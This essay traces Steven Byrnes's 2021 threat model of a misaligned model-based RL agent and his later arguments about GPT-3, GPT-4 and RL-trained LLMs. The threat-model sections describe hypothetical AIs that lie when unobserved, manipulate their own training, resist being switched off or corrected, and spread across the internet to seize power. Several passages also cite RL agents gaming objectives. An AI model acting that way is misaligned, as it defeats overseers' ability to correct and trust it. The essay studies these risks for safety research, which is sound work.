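# Steven Byrnes's 2021 model-based RL threat model and the progress of large language models

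## What Byrnes predicted in March 2021

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher in Boston and a Research Fellow at the Astera Institute. He studies the algorithms of the human brain to learn what they imply about future AI. According to the Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes* page, he has a physics PhD from UC Berkeley and worked as a physicist in academia and industry before turning to AI safety.

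On 25 March 2021, Byrnes published *My AGI Threat Model*, subtitled "Misaligned Model-Based RL Agent". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can learn and do the whole range of intellectual work that humans do. Following the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, Byrnes used "threat model" to mean a story about how people develop AGI, what the AGI then looks like, and how it might cause a catastrophe. In a linkpost the next day, *A case for AGI safety research far in advance*, he explained that he had taken safety ideas he liked, old and new, and recast them for the kind of AGI he found most plausible. This was a reinforcement learning agent, whereas the systems that went on to dominate the field were language models.

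### Two kinds of AI in early 2021

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward later. A model-free RL system learns which actions earn reward in which situations, but it cannot predict what its actions will lead to. In model-based RL, the agent also learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. The best-known example in early 2021 was DeepMind's MuZero, which played Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari games at a very high level. MuZero learned a model of each game without being given the rules. It then searched through imagined sequences of moves inside that model, guided by a learned estimate of how good each imagined position was.

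A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers first train to predict text and then adjust with further training. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had gone through little more than the first step, and its training involved no RL. To get useful work out of it, people wrote an opening whose most likely continuation would perform the task they wanted done, a method Shah called "prompt programming" in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #152*.

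This worked well for many language tasks and badly for mathematics. In April 2021 Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of safety research, covered a new test of challenging high school math problems. Language models got about 5 to 7% of them right, even after extra training on mathematical text. A simple extrapolation suggested that a model would need 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network; GPT-3 had about 10^11) to reach 40%. Letting the models write out their working before answering lowered their scores.

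### The architecture

Byrnes's AGI has four parts. It learns three of them, and programmers write the fourth.

The world-model predicts what will happen and holds the agent's concepts, from football to differentiating both sides of an equation. The planner (Byrnes writes "planner / actor") proposes actions and plans, using the world-model to predict what each would lead to and the value function to assess whether that would be desirable. Byrnes thought the long debate about whether future AIs would be goal-directed at all was moot for this kind of agent, because it pursues goals by design.

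The reward function is the programmed rule that issues the reward. It can be as crude as a check on whether someone is pressing a button. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of how good a situation, idea or plan is, in terms of expected future reward. In the textbook version,

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where s is the present situation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow it, E is the average over the ways things might go, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent cannot compute this sum, since most of it lies in the future. It improves its guess one step at a time by temporal-difference learning:

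V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it has just reached, and α sets how much a single experience changes the estimate.

Suppose an agent is stuck on an equation, and the thought "try differentiating both sides" has a value of 2. The agent tries it, receives no reward, and gets a simpler equation with a value of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of α = 0.1, the new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the error is 9 − 2 = 7, and the thought's value rises to 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.7. The thought has become more attractive without any reward so far. Byrnes assumed some generalization of this rule, in which the value function takes concepts in the world-model as input.

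His default picture was one extremely long training run, in which the three learned parts start from random settings and learn common sense from scratch, as he thinks the brain does. No such system exists. In a December 2025 review, *My AGI safety research*, he described the design as a not-yet-invented variation on actor-critic model-based RL. Actor-critic systems have one part that chooses actions and another that scores them. He also wrote that his main threat model was the same as in 2019.

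Orders of magnitude more researchers were working on learning algorithms than on what reward function would keep a very capable agent under human control. Byrnes therefore expected that when the learning algorithms were approaching AGI, most people would still be using very simple reward functions, such as a reward for correct answers to math problems. He made an exception for rewards that help a system learn, such as a bonus for novelty. He thought simple rewards would produce AIs that were unfit for robots or consumer products but good enough for publishing papers and raising money. When researchers did turn to the control problem, he expected them to proceed by trial and error, using rewards such as human approval of the AI's text or, if they were reckless, a rising bank balance.

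### Why he expected this design

One reason was that the design looked to Byrnes like a natural extension of systems such as MuZero. The more important reason was that he thinks human intelligence works more or less this way. If it does, the design is known to work, while every other route to AGI is unproven. Researchers could also reach the same design through neuroscience, since working out the brain's learning algorithm would lead them to the machine that AI engineers were already approaching.

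A companion post, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, adds an argument from the history of engineering. People who wanted flapping-wing aircraft studied wings and aerodynamics and then built the aircraft, rather than breeding them over thousands of simulated generations. Likewise, humans wrote every well-known learning algorithm, and Byrnes expected them to write the one for AGI too, then plug in whatever reward function was easy and obvious.

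If one accepts his neuroscience, these arguments make a decent case that the design is feasible. The case that it would be built first is weaker, because an approach whose feasibility was less certain could still take less time to develop.

Byrnes attached particular importance to continual learning, or online learning as he called it: lasting updates to the learned parts while the system is in use. He called it unavoidable, for these reasons:

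- An AGI has to be able to pick up a new idea in conversation and refer back to it indefinitely, which requires updates to the world-model.
- A new idea is of little use until the agent learns when to apply it. If someone tells the AGI about differentiating both sides, the value function has to attach a value to that idea and refine it case by case.
- Hard problems break into subproblems. An agent that wants a better microscope and realizes that a smaller laser would make one possible needs some way for "invent a smaller laser" to become valuable in its turn.

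The companion post makes the claim more specific with the example of an AGI that is asked a question at time 0 and answers at time 10. Byrnes claims that what the system learns between times 0 and 5 is essential to its thinking between times 5 and 10. On this view, continual learning is part of how the agent thinks, and engineers could not just add it afterwards to keep a finished product up to date. A commenter replied almost immediately that GPT-3 was evidence against this.

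### How the agent goes wrong

Byrnes sorts the dangers into two existing categories. Outer alignment concerns whether the reward function captures what the designers want. Inner alignment concerns whether the value function is true to the reward function, meaning that it correctly forecasts total future reward. A commenter pointed out that this does not mean the two functions are equal. If reward comes from being high up, a person at the top of a slide gets a lot of reward but is in a low-value position, because they will soon be at the bottom. Byrnes agreed and changed his wording.

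The outer alignment problem starts with the reward function, which is code, and nobody knows how to write "what we want" in code. Simpler stand-ins run into Goodhart's law: when an agent optimizes hard for a rough measure of something, the measure stops tracking it. Human feedback could correct the reward function during training, but it is expensive, and people can't always tell whether the AI did the right thing, let alone whether it did so for the right reason. Useful additions to the reward function also carry risk, since an agent with a built-in reward for curiosity may come to care about novelty more than anything its designers had in mind.

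The inner problem begins with the reward function and the value function taking different inputs. A reward function takes in whatever its programmers connect it to, perhaps a button or a camera feed, while a value function takes in concepts. You can't like football until you have a concept of it, even if you would find it rewarding once you encountered it. You can also like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, which no simple reward function could score. So the agent keeps acquiring things to care about that its reward function can't evaluate.

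Several kinds of failure follow. One is ambiguity, which Byrnes illustrates with the difference between punishing lies and punishing getting caught. Suppose programmers give the AI a reward of −1 each time they catch it lying, and they catch all ten lies it tells in training. A value function that puts −1 on lying fits this record perfectly, and so does one that puts −1 on getting caught. Later the AI meets a question whose answer nobody can check, where a false reply would gain it something worth 0.5. The first value function scores the lie at −0.5 and the second at +0.5, so the two agents behave differently for the first time. Imperfect supervision makes this worse, because if the programmers had missed three of the ten lies, the record would fit the second value function better than the first.

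Credit assignment can also fail, because the agent has to infer what caused a reward and can infer wrongly. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, for example, felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and took them for love, when she was coming down with the flu. The reward function may also instill conflicting desires. Byrnes likes candy and likes being healthy, and when his desire for candy is weak, he can throw out all his candy and arrange not to buy more. Designers who hoped for a balance of motives might similarly get an agent in which one motive has shut out the rest, and they might not be able to predict which one.

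An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goals are defined in terms of a picture of the world that then changes. The goal "do what I want" seems clear while the AI thinks of its programmer as a single rational agent, but much less clear once it understands that people hold contradictory wants that shift with context. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, converts to panpsychism (the view that mind is everywhere), and stops valuing human lives above those of ants.

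Finally, an agent that understands its own training may manipulate it to protect its current goals. People do this when they leave a phone across the room to avoid being tempted by it.

Most of these illustrations come from human life. They give good reason to think that a learner of this kind *can* fail in these ways, but little idea of how often one would. Byrnes allowed that values might sometimes converge on the reward, especially if the reward is simple.

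The danger of a wrong goal comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining power. *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), summarizing a report by Joseph Carlsmith, gives the usual reason, which is that power helps an agent achieve its objectives by widening its options. Byrnes argues that most possible goals would lead an agent to seek these means. He suggests that a word picked at random from the dictionary will probably name something an agent could want more of, or want to be more certain of, without limit. This is a loose argument, since training doesn't pick goals at random. In his more careful example, the goal is almost correct. A programmer who badly wants to solve climate change tries to build an AGI that wants whatever the programmer wants, but small errors in training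 lead it to want climate change solved for its own sake. The AGI then has a reason to resist anyone who would switch it off or change its mind, so it lacks what safety researchers call corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction.

### The six assumptions

Byrnes then set out what would have to be true for all this to end in catastrophe.

1. The AGI's values are at least sometimes misaligned in this power-seeking way, and ordinary debugging does not fix it. Developers could have a misbehaving AGI in front of them, reproduce the fault at will, and still not know what to do.
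2. More and more groups can train such an AGI, and nobody can easily monitor or stop them. AI ideas tend to become public, and the world already held several billion graphics chips.
3. There is no widely accepted argument that safe values are impossible in this kind of AGI, so people keep trying plausible-sounding schemes.
4. There is no easy, low-risk way to find out whether a scheme works. An AGI goes on learning after it leaves any test environment, so good behavior in the test settles little.
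5. A safer architecture doesn't exist, or needs many years and many new insights.
6. Once misaligned AGIs are improving and copying themselves across the internet, things may go very badly even if other people build aligned ones. The misaligned AGIs can steal, lie and start wars, and they may have a head start.

He took the first two as the default and considered the next three very likely. In the sixth, he claimed only that things *may* go badly. He thought that together they pointed to a series of worsening accidents over some number of years, ending in a catastrophe that humanity could not coordinate to prevent.

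In that story, Byrnes assumed a slow takeoff, meaning that AI takes years to pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He chose this as the easier case rather than as a forecast, reasoning that if humanity is doomed under a slow takeoff, it is even more doomed under a fast one. He told a commenter that he hadn't thought very much about takeoff speeds, and by 2025 he expected a very fast takeoff.

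Shah disagreed with some details but thought it was a good threat model to think about. In the Alignment Newsletter, he praised it for being fairly concrete about what AGI looks like and for telling a plausible story of how people would build AGI and how it would cause trouble. He thought the scenario's plausibility still needed work, because changes to the story could change which research was worth doing.

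### Which claims later events could test

Byrnes's story combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. The broadest is that AGI will be a model-based RL agent with these four parts. He gave no date for this and argued that safety research would be urgent even if AGI were definitely a century away. So impressive language models can count against this claim, but only an AGI built some other way would refute it.

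The claim that AGI needs continual learning is easier to check, because each of his arguments is about a specific ability. One can test whether a system whose parameters stay fixed during use can retain a new idea, get better at applying it, and set itself useful subproblems. The claim about reward functions is even easier to check, because it concerns how researchers spend their time and what they choose to reward, which one can observe before AGI exists.

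Byrnes's remaining claim is that this AI would be misaligned by default. He based it on how one particular design works, so a language model's behavior is evidence for or against it only as far as the model resembles that design. Even if he was wrong about which AI would arrive first, he could be right about the danger of the one he described.

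## How he answered GPT-3 and GPT-4, 2021 to 2023

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, apparently wrote the comment under *My AGI Threat Model* that cited GPT-3 against Byrnes's view of continual learning. The commenter mentions his own "learning normativity" agenda, and abramdemski's posts in the AI Alignment Forum series *Pointing at Normativity* include a research agenda of that name.

Demski doubted that developers would build AGI to keep updating its parameters during use. The field was moving toward offline learning, in which engineers train a network on a huge dataset and then freeze its parameters before anyone uses it. GPT-3 worked this way, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Only its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it processes text, changed. According to Demski, people had concluded from GPT-3 that with enough variety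 in training, "learning-to-learn is inevitable".

Demski thought this already covered holding a conversation and learning a new idea from it. He suggested that developers could add a separate memory for the model to write to and read from, so that it could refer back to the idea later. He found Byrnes's points about the value function more interesting, but thought new architectures could plausibly handle those too. Byrnes answered that a lot of reasonable people agreed with Demski and that it was hard to know for sure. He pointed to *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* in support of his own view.

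### Solving the same problem twice

In that post, Byrnes distinguishes an outer algorithm, which programmers write to edit the network's parameters, from an inner algorithm, which is the trained network. For GPT-3, the outer algorithm is gradient descent, which nudges the parameters to reduce prediction errors.

An AGI that believes demand curves slope down might read that many studies find no unemployment from minimum wages. It would have to reconcile the two and build on the result. A person does this the same way whether studying or solving a problem at work. In a system like GPT-3, gradient descent would do it during training and store the result in the parameters. After training, the network would have to do it without gradient descent and store the result in activations. Developers would therefore need two different solutions to what Byrnes considers the core problem of AGI, and they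 would understand only one of them.

He also saw a conflict in the training. Say the task is to read a biology textbook and answer quiz questions. The network can succeed by learning from the book or by using biology already stored in its weights. The more it has stored, the less pressure there is on it to become a good learner. Evolution avoided this conflict because a genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so a human has to learn nearly everything after birth.

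Byrnes called this probably the weakest link in his case, and Demski's objection directly challenges it. If varied training produces a learner automatically, nobody has to solve the problem a second time. Ordinary text also puts some pressure on a network to learn as it reads, because background knowledge can't supply the names and events in a newly invented story. GPT-3 was decent evidence that this kind of learning exists, but much weaker evidence about how far it can go.

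Byrnes gave his own view of where it stops in an exchange with Rohin Shah under the same post. He wrote that a person seeing a banana hat for the first time would immediately know roughly what it weighs and how to handle it, by combining what they know about bananas and hats. He thought GPT-3's activations did something like this. But he thought a person could not learn linear algebra without lasting changes to the brain's synapses, because too many of the new concepts build on one another.

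Shah accepted this for humans but saw no reason for it to hold for AI, which could keep what it learned in an external memory. Byrnes replied that storage space was not the main problem. Someone who takes a job repairing bicycles gradually acquires thousands of connected pieces of knowledge, each of which comes to mind when relevant. A pile of notes doesn't work like that, and people miss more of what is in it as it grows.

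Shah proposed that the crux of their disagreement was whether an AGI could be reasonably efficient without editing its own parameters after training. Shah thought it could, but Byrnes disagreed. Byrnes also wanted to replace "efficient" with "effective", because he believed that more computing power would not remove the limitation.

Shah and Byrnes disagreed less in practice than this suggests. Shah expected developers to keep retraining their systems, with days or more between updates. Byrnes expected that if some future GPT became an AGI, it would be because someone had added a way for it to update its parameters as it worked. So an LLM that built up a new field of knowledge over months with frozen parameters would count against Byrnes's view, but one that managed it only after developers added continual learning would be close to what he predicted.

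### Whether imitation could produce new ideas

Another commenter on the threat model post thought the world-model alone might be enough. A model that predicts human mathematicians well could suggest intermediate results to an automatic theorem prover, and together they could work through the mathematics of AI safety.

Byrnes was pessimistic because there are far too many possible next thoughts to try them all, and he believed a system needs RL to learn which kinds of thought are useful in which situations. He compared this to chess, where a program that learns from human moves can play about as well as humans but not much better, while a program trained with RL can play much better. He said people could already try the experiment with GPT-3 to see if he was wrong, but he didn't expect it to work, "except maybe on toy examples".

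The commenter answered that human mathematicians also work by matching old patterns to new problems, and that if GPT kept growing, AGI was very close. Byrnes replied that humans began with no mathematics, so somebody had to find the patterns first.

The theorem-proving experiment tests imitation, but a language model could also learn to prove theorems through RL, with a reward for each correct proof. If that worked, it would show that Byrnes had expected too little of language models, but it would also support his claim that they were missing RL.

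### The 2023 categories

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in April Byrnes published *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. An LLM plateau-ist thinks LLMs will stop improving before they reach transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would radically change the world. Byrnes counted himself as one. In a footnote he offered a weaker version, in which LLMs merely slow down enough for another approach to reach TAI first.

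He sorted the possible forms of TAI into six categories, A to F. A and B are kinds of LLM. C is broader, and he thought it could include many designs he had never thought of. D and E are less like LLMs, and they differ in whether they use deep neural networks, the many-layered kind that LLMs use. The brain's networks are not "deep" in this sense, and Byrnes expected TAI to fall into E.

He gave his confidence in words rather than percentages. He put "pretty low weight" on A and B, mainly for theoretical reasons, and the same on C, though he was nervous about ruling it out. He gave F negligible weight. He thought E was the most likely, and he seemed to be the only full-time researcher on extinction risk from AI who thought so.

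He didn't think the choice between D and E mattered much for safety, because a model-based RL agent could arise in C, D or E. His 2021 design specifies what each part does but not what kind of network does it. MuZero's learned parts, for instance, are deep networks. His threat model is therefore harder to refute than his bet on E. An AGI built from deep networks would prove the bet wrong but might still be the kind of agent he was worried about.

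One commenter thought the framing was too coarse, because "LLMs won't get there" could mean several things. It could mean that today's design won't get there just by being made larger. It could mean that a transformer, the type of network GPT uses, won't get there by learning to predict text but would with other kinds of data or another objective. Or it could mean that a language model would get there, but only with a different architecture or training process. These claims have different implications for policy, and since Byrnes didn't give his reasons, readers couldn't tell how much he was ruling out.

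### Why a plateau would be no comfort

Most of the post is about what follows if LLMs do stall. Byrnes was annoyed by people who treated a stall as a reason not to worry about extinction. The writer Venkatesh Rao, for example, had argued that a language model would not become a powerful agent, but that an AI with a robot body could. Byrnes doubted that TAI would need a body. He said that if it did, people would obviously build AIs with bodies eventually, and the question would then be whether those were dangerous.

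He also didn't think a plateau would put TAI decades away. He felt fairly sure it wouldn't arrive in 2023 and thought it probably wouldn't in 2024. He was increasingly uncertain about later years, because 10 or 20 years is long enough for researchers to invent a new technique and scale it up.

He would have been slightly less worried if he had believed that A-type systems could become TAI. He explained in the comments that he was comparing them with AI in which RL plays a much more central role, and he thought that more RL generally makes an AI more dangerous.

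These views led him to an unusual position on the pause in giant AI experiments that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was then campaigning for. He thought a pause in training ever-larger models was probably good if TAI would come from A or B, maybe good if it would come from C, and probably counterproductive otherwise. Outside C, he saw algorithms as the main obstacle. With better ones, he thought, the computing power behind GPT-4 would be plenty, and perhaps far more than necessary, since he estimated that a human brain does less computation per second than one good graphics chip. If a pause stopped companies from competing on size, they might put more work into algorithms.

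A commenter objected that better LLMs would speed up all research, including research on algorithms, so pausing them could buy time after all. Byrnes agreed this was one consideration among several, but he put LLM assistants in the same category as programming tools like PyTorch and websites like Stack Overflow, which help researchers without greatly speeding up their work. This was among the easiest of the post's claims about LLMs to check later.

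### What GPT-4 changed

When a commenter asked how well his view had predicted GPT-4 and what it implied for GPT-5, Byrnes declined to argue from his forecasting record, which he called "basically nonexistent", and gave no forecast for GPT-5. When asked in a follow-up whether GPT-4 had surprised him, he gave a short history of his views.

He had started blogging about AI safety just after GPT-2 came out in 2019, and some of his first posts asked what would happen if a later GPT became dangerous. He didn't remember having a strong opinion on whether one would. As he studied the brain, where RL has a much larger role, he came to believe that AI would need RL to become dangerously capable. He still believed this in 2023 but considered the question unsettled.

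By then LLMs involved some RL. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its scores become the reward. Byrnes said this didn't count, because it was only a fine-tuning step, whereas RL is central to how the brain works. Elsewhere in the comments he wrote that LLMs had largely succeeded by giving up on RL, which researchers still couldn't get to work well. That fairly described LLMs at the time, since their abilities came mostly from predicting text. But "central" is a matter of degree, and he didn't say how much RL an LLM would need before it counted.

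GPT-4 itself changed his views very little. He used it only for copyediting and had got little useful work out of it, though he said he might be bad at prompting. He was more impressed that some reasonable people who had spent far more time with LLMs thought GPT was rapidly approaching the singularity. They had also made him less sure about whether LLMs could be powerful enough to overthrow humanity while falling well short of the best possible AI, a possibility he hadn't really considered until the previous month. He still bet against it, but not confidently enough to discourage anyone from preparing for it.

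His candid account shows that GPT-4's performance could have done little to change his mind, because his doubts came from a theory about algorithms and he had not publicly tied it to a list of things LLMs would fail to do.

### The case he kept to himself

Byrnes deliberately left out a list of what he thought LLMs lacked, because he thought that developing TAI soon would be bad. If his ideas were right, publishing them could help someone build TAI sooner, and if they were wrong, withholding them would do no harm. He saw benefits in publishing too, but thought the risks mostly outweighed them. He asked other AI researchers not to share their relevant ideas publicly either.

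The policy makes sense given his beliefs, but it leaves readers little to assess. The 2021 posts contain part of the case, mainly the arguments about continual learning and RL as a way of finding new ideas. In 2023 he described the need for RL as "just one of many things" that LLMs lacked. Nobody else can check his unpublished arguments for mistakes, or tell whether a new LLM has done something that one of them ruled out.

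He made the claim somewhat clearer in a July 2024 reply to the AI researcher Dileep George. He expected that LLMs were not the right kind of algorithm for powerful future AGI that can do innovative science. He used "plateau", a word he came to regret, to mean a ceiling on what LLMs could ever do, and they could keep improving at many other things beneath it. In the comments he said he held this view with less swagger than well-known LLM skeptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, and that his version was closer to "I expect LLMs to plateau before TAI" (transformative AI), followed by a shrug.

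The commenter Byrnes was answering objected that nobody could know in advance that LLMs wouldn't reach AGI, though he did not claim that they would. He suggested that a much larger LLM, repeatedly retrained on problems and solutions that earlier versions had generated, might be clumsy and wasteful but just good enough to develop a better kind of AI within a year or two. He knew of nothing he could study that would make him confident either way. Byrnes replied that his post was about the scenario in which human researchers invent AGI without LLMs, and that he would probably not debate how likely that was, for the same reason he had given in 2023.

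## Why reinforcement learning on LLMs did not change his mind, 2025 to early 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an LLM that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Engineers train models like this with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct ones. In 2023 Byrnes had attributed the success of LLMs largely to giving up on RL. Now companies were bringing it back, using a reward he had predicted in 2021, for correct answers to math problems. Byrnes still thought that the agent he had described was mostly not taking shape inside LLMs.

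RL on LLMs lacks some parts of Byrnes's 2021 agent. That agent has a value function, but GRPO, the RL method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, doesn't learn one. It scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. *RL in Name Only* (2025) goes further, arguing that the usual setup for training LLMs with RL doesn't quite need RL methods, partly because the model's "situation" is only the text it has written so far. That fits a math problem better than it fits a coding agent, which also gets error messages and test results from outside.

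Byrnes's own case rests on where an LLM's abilities come from, and on what kind of AI could go beyond them.

### A sudden arrival

In June 2025 Byrnes published *Foom & Doom 1*, the first of two posts on how superintelligence (ASI) might arrive. "Foom" is slang for an AI going from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. He wrote that LLMs would never reach ASI, no matter how companies extended them with data, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) or surrounding software. He didn't argue for this in the post, and said he could be wrong.

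What he did argue for was the alternative. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and that one design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet. Once someone finds it, he expects events to move quickly:

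- Training a human-level AI would take less than a thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. One gaming graphics card might be enough.
- Going from the first version that seems clearly relevant to AGI to full ASI would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario about LLM progress, which has millions of person-years of work crossing the same gap.
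- That step would last two years at most, and possibly less than a week.

He guessed that the new paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes bases his small estimate of the research needed on a contrast with LLMs. An LLM gets human knowledge easily by imitating text, so it becomes useful early and then has trouble going further. A system that starts from nothing has to build its own knowledge, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. He thinks most of the work is in getting such a system to do anything impressive, and that whatever gets it to human level will also take it beyond that level.

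His 2021 story assumed a slow takeoff with worsening accidents along the way, but the 2025 version has almost no warning. He expected developers probably wouldn't deploy the new AI before it was superintelligent, since they would do better to spend their time improving it. This makes the forecast hard to check early, because the dangerous design should look unimpressive until shortly before it works.

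In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for a slower takeoff. He said that people usually get a bad version of a technology before a good one, and that they would run the bad version on huge clusters. So more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would have a less efficient system automating large parts of AI research. Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with Go, where AI took many years to get through the human range. He estimated that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human's level to strongly superhuman. He gave around a 3% chance that a small team would go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of larger groups and with fewer than about 32 high-end chips.

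Greenblatt added that developers could mix imitation into the new design, which would make it useful sooner and make the jump more gradual. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a module in Alice's brain makes her repeat whatever she heard Bob say in the same context. The module would hinder her understanding of him, because sometimes she ought to say "huh?" instead. Byrnes expected a hybrid to be no better than an LLM, and his claim about fast progress only covers systems that do impressive things LLMs can't.

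Another commenter, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought Byrnes had picked the wrong part of the brain. To this commenter, the cortex seemed to do roughly what an LLM does, which is build a giant predictive model of the world, so AGI might be an LLM with the other parts "stapled" on. This is a serious challenge because such a system could be close to the 2021 architecture, with an LLM as the world-model. Byrnes answered a similar suggestion by saying that the cortex is the secret of human intelligence, and that LLM researchers already know about the other components, such as temporal-difference learning, and use them where they help. That answer depends on the cortex having a learning algorithm very different from an LLM's, but Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works.

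### Why he discounts friendly LLMs

In early 2026 Liron Shapira, host of the Doom Debates podcast, told Byrnes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had shaken some of his own expectations because it could do long, valuable tasks, then stop and wait for instructions. Byrnes answered that Claude's apparent niceness was no evidence either way about more powerful future AI.

Byrnes had given his reasons in February, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Random actions would essentially never found a company and run it for years, so if an AI does this, something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

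One is consequentialism, in which the AI has a goal and a search or learning process finds actions that achieve it. RL and model-based planning both work this way. Byrnes says they turn harmless-sounding goals into dangerous ones, so that "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human if drugging scores highest. By "ruthless" he means that nothing in the process favors kindness or honesty except where they help achieve the goal.

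The other source of competence is imitation. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of LLM training, the model learns to predict what a person would write next. Engineers then have it output that prediction, so what it predicts is what it does. Byrnes says humans can't imitate this way, because someone who hears speech still has to work out how to move their larynx to produce it. An LLM skips that step, and it picks up ordinary human decency and skill together. He therefore credits Claude's mildness to the people whose text it learned from, and an AI that got its competence from consequentialism would not inherit that mildness.

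If Byrnes is right about the source of the mildness, his conclusion follows. But it also means that almost nothing an LLM does, including behaving well, can count against his forecast. The evidence has to come from RL agents, and Byrnes cites the experience of people who built them in the 2010s and DeepMind's 2020 collection of cases in which agents met an objective as written but not as intended. Those cases are good evidence that RL agents exploit whatever is rewarded, but weaker evidence about an agent that starts with an LLM's detailed knowledge of what people want.

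Victor Levoso, commenting on the February post, also found the account of imitation too shallow. He argued that humans invent things, so a perfect imitator of humans would too, and if LLMs can't, it is because they imitate badly. Byrnes partly agreed. He thinks an LLM can imitate "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate the process by which Joe changes during the month, at least not well enough to carry over to a subject missing from its training data.

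### Ten bits

All this assumes that LLMs still get their abilities mainly from imitation, even after RLVR. In the interview with Liron, Byrnes called RLVR a little consequentialism sprinkled on top, and gave two reasons for thinking the amount is small.

The first is how little the model learns from each attempt. If it writes 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) while solving a problem and then learns whether its answer was right, it gets at most one bit of information from that result. In pretraining, a text of the same length gives the model 10,000 chances to compare its guess with the correct token, so using the same amount of computing power for both doesn't mean the model learns the same amount.

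The second is an estimate of what RLVR adds. Byrnes cited a finding that when an RLVR-trained model gets a problem right on its first try, the model from before RLVR can usually get it within a thousand. If training raises the chance of success from p to nearly 1, its contribution in bits is about

log₂(1/p) = log₂(1000) ≈ 10

For comparison, he put the chance that an untrained network would hit on the right answer at one in a googol (10^100). By the same formula, going from that chance to reliably getting the answer right takes about 332 bits, and pretraining supplies most of those bits.

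Byrnes didn't name the paper, but it is probably Yue et al. (2025), one of three he cited in February. Yue and colleagues let models make many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem. With enough attempts, the base models, which had only been pretrained, caught up and then solved more.

The other two papers get similar results without RL. Karan and Du (2025) changed only how they sampled answers from a base model, favoring whole answers to which the model assigned high probability, and roughly matched RL on several tests. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) adjusted a base model's internal activity at selected moments to trigger reasoning steps it could already perform. Intervening on 12% of tokens closed up to 91% of the gap with a reasoning model on math tests. This suggests that RLVR mostly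 teaches a model when to use skills it already has.

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA paper by Liu and colleagues, offers contrary evidence. They trained a small model with RL for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it found solution paths "entirely absent" from the base model. Byrnes, who said he had only skimmed the paper, discussed it in the comments on his July 2026 post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will almost never solve the problem. If RL raises that rate to 95%, the model will solve it often, without having learned any new kind of step.

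This is a fair reply to the word "absent", but it undermines the ten-bit estimate. The base model's chance of success is 0.1^20, or one in 10^20, and the trained model's is 0.95^20, or about 36%. By the formula above, RL has contributed about 65 bits. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how long the problems are, and companies have been training models on longer and longer tasks. The number of tries a base model needs is weak evidence of how much RL matters for a week of programming.

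Levoso also worried that RL's share of training keeps growing and that papers on earlier models may soon stop applying. Another commenter on the July post thought one of the cited papers was right about early RLVR models but probably explained less and less over time. Byrnes conceded that the paper was old by the field's standards and didn't study frontier models. He also lowered his guess for RLVR's share of training compute from over 50% to 20% after a reader questioned it, which shows how little outsiders know about frontier training.

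Another objection is that the information count, even if correct, doesn't matter, because a few bits could change a model's goals or its general way of reasoning, while billions of bits go to facts like which pastry a bakery is known for. Byrnes agreed with much of this but thought pretraining shapes goals too, since a base model will complete "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. He also pointed out that models' written reasoning was still mostly readable. An adult mathematician's notes would baffle her teenage self, so if RL had changed an LLM's thinking that much, he would expect its reasoning to baffle us. A commenter replied that readable notes can come from very unfamiliar thinking, as they do with human experts. Readable reasoning is therefore decent evidence that RL has not totally transformed a model's thinking, but it is weak evidence against a smaller change that still matters.

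### Why imitation can't teach a model to keep learning

The thin-layer argument could stop applying as companies do more RL. In 2026, Byrnes separately published another argument, about continual learning, that doesn't depend on how much RL they do. He had called continual learning unavoidable in 2021. His example is the deep Q-network, DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play Atari games from scratch by RL.

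1. The Q-network improves because a rule permanently changes its weights (its learned parameters) over millions of steps, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. Suppose engineers train an LLM-style network to predict the Q-network's moves throughout this process, and then freeze the imitator's weights.
3. To go on improving as its teacher would, the imitator now has to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations.
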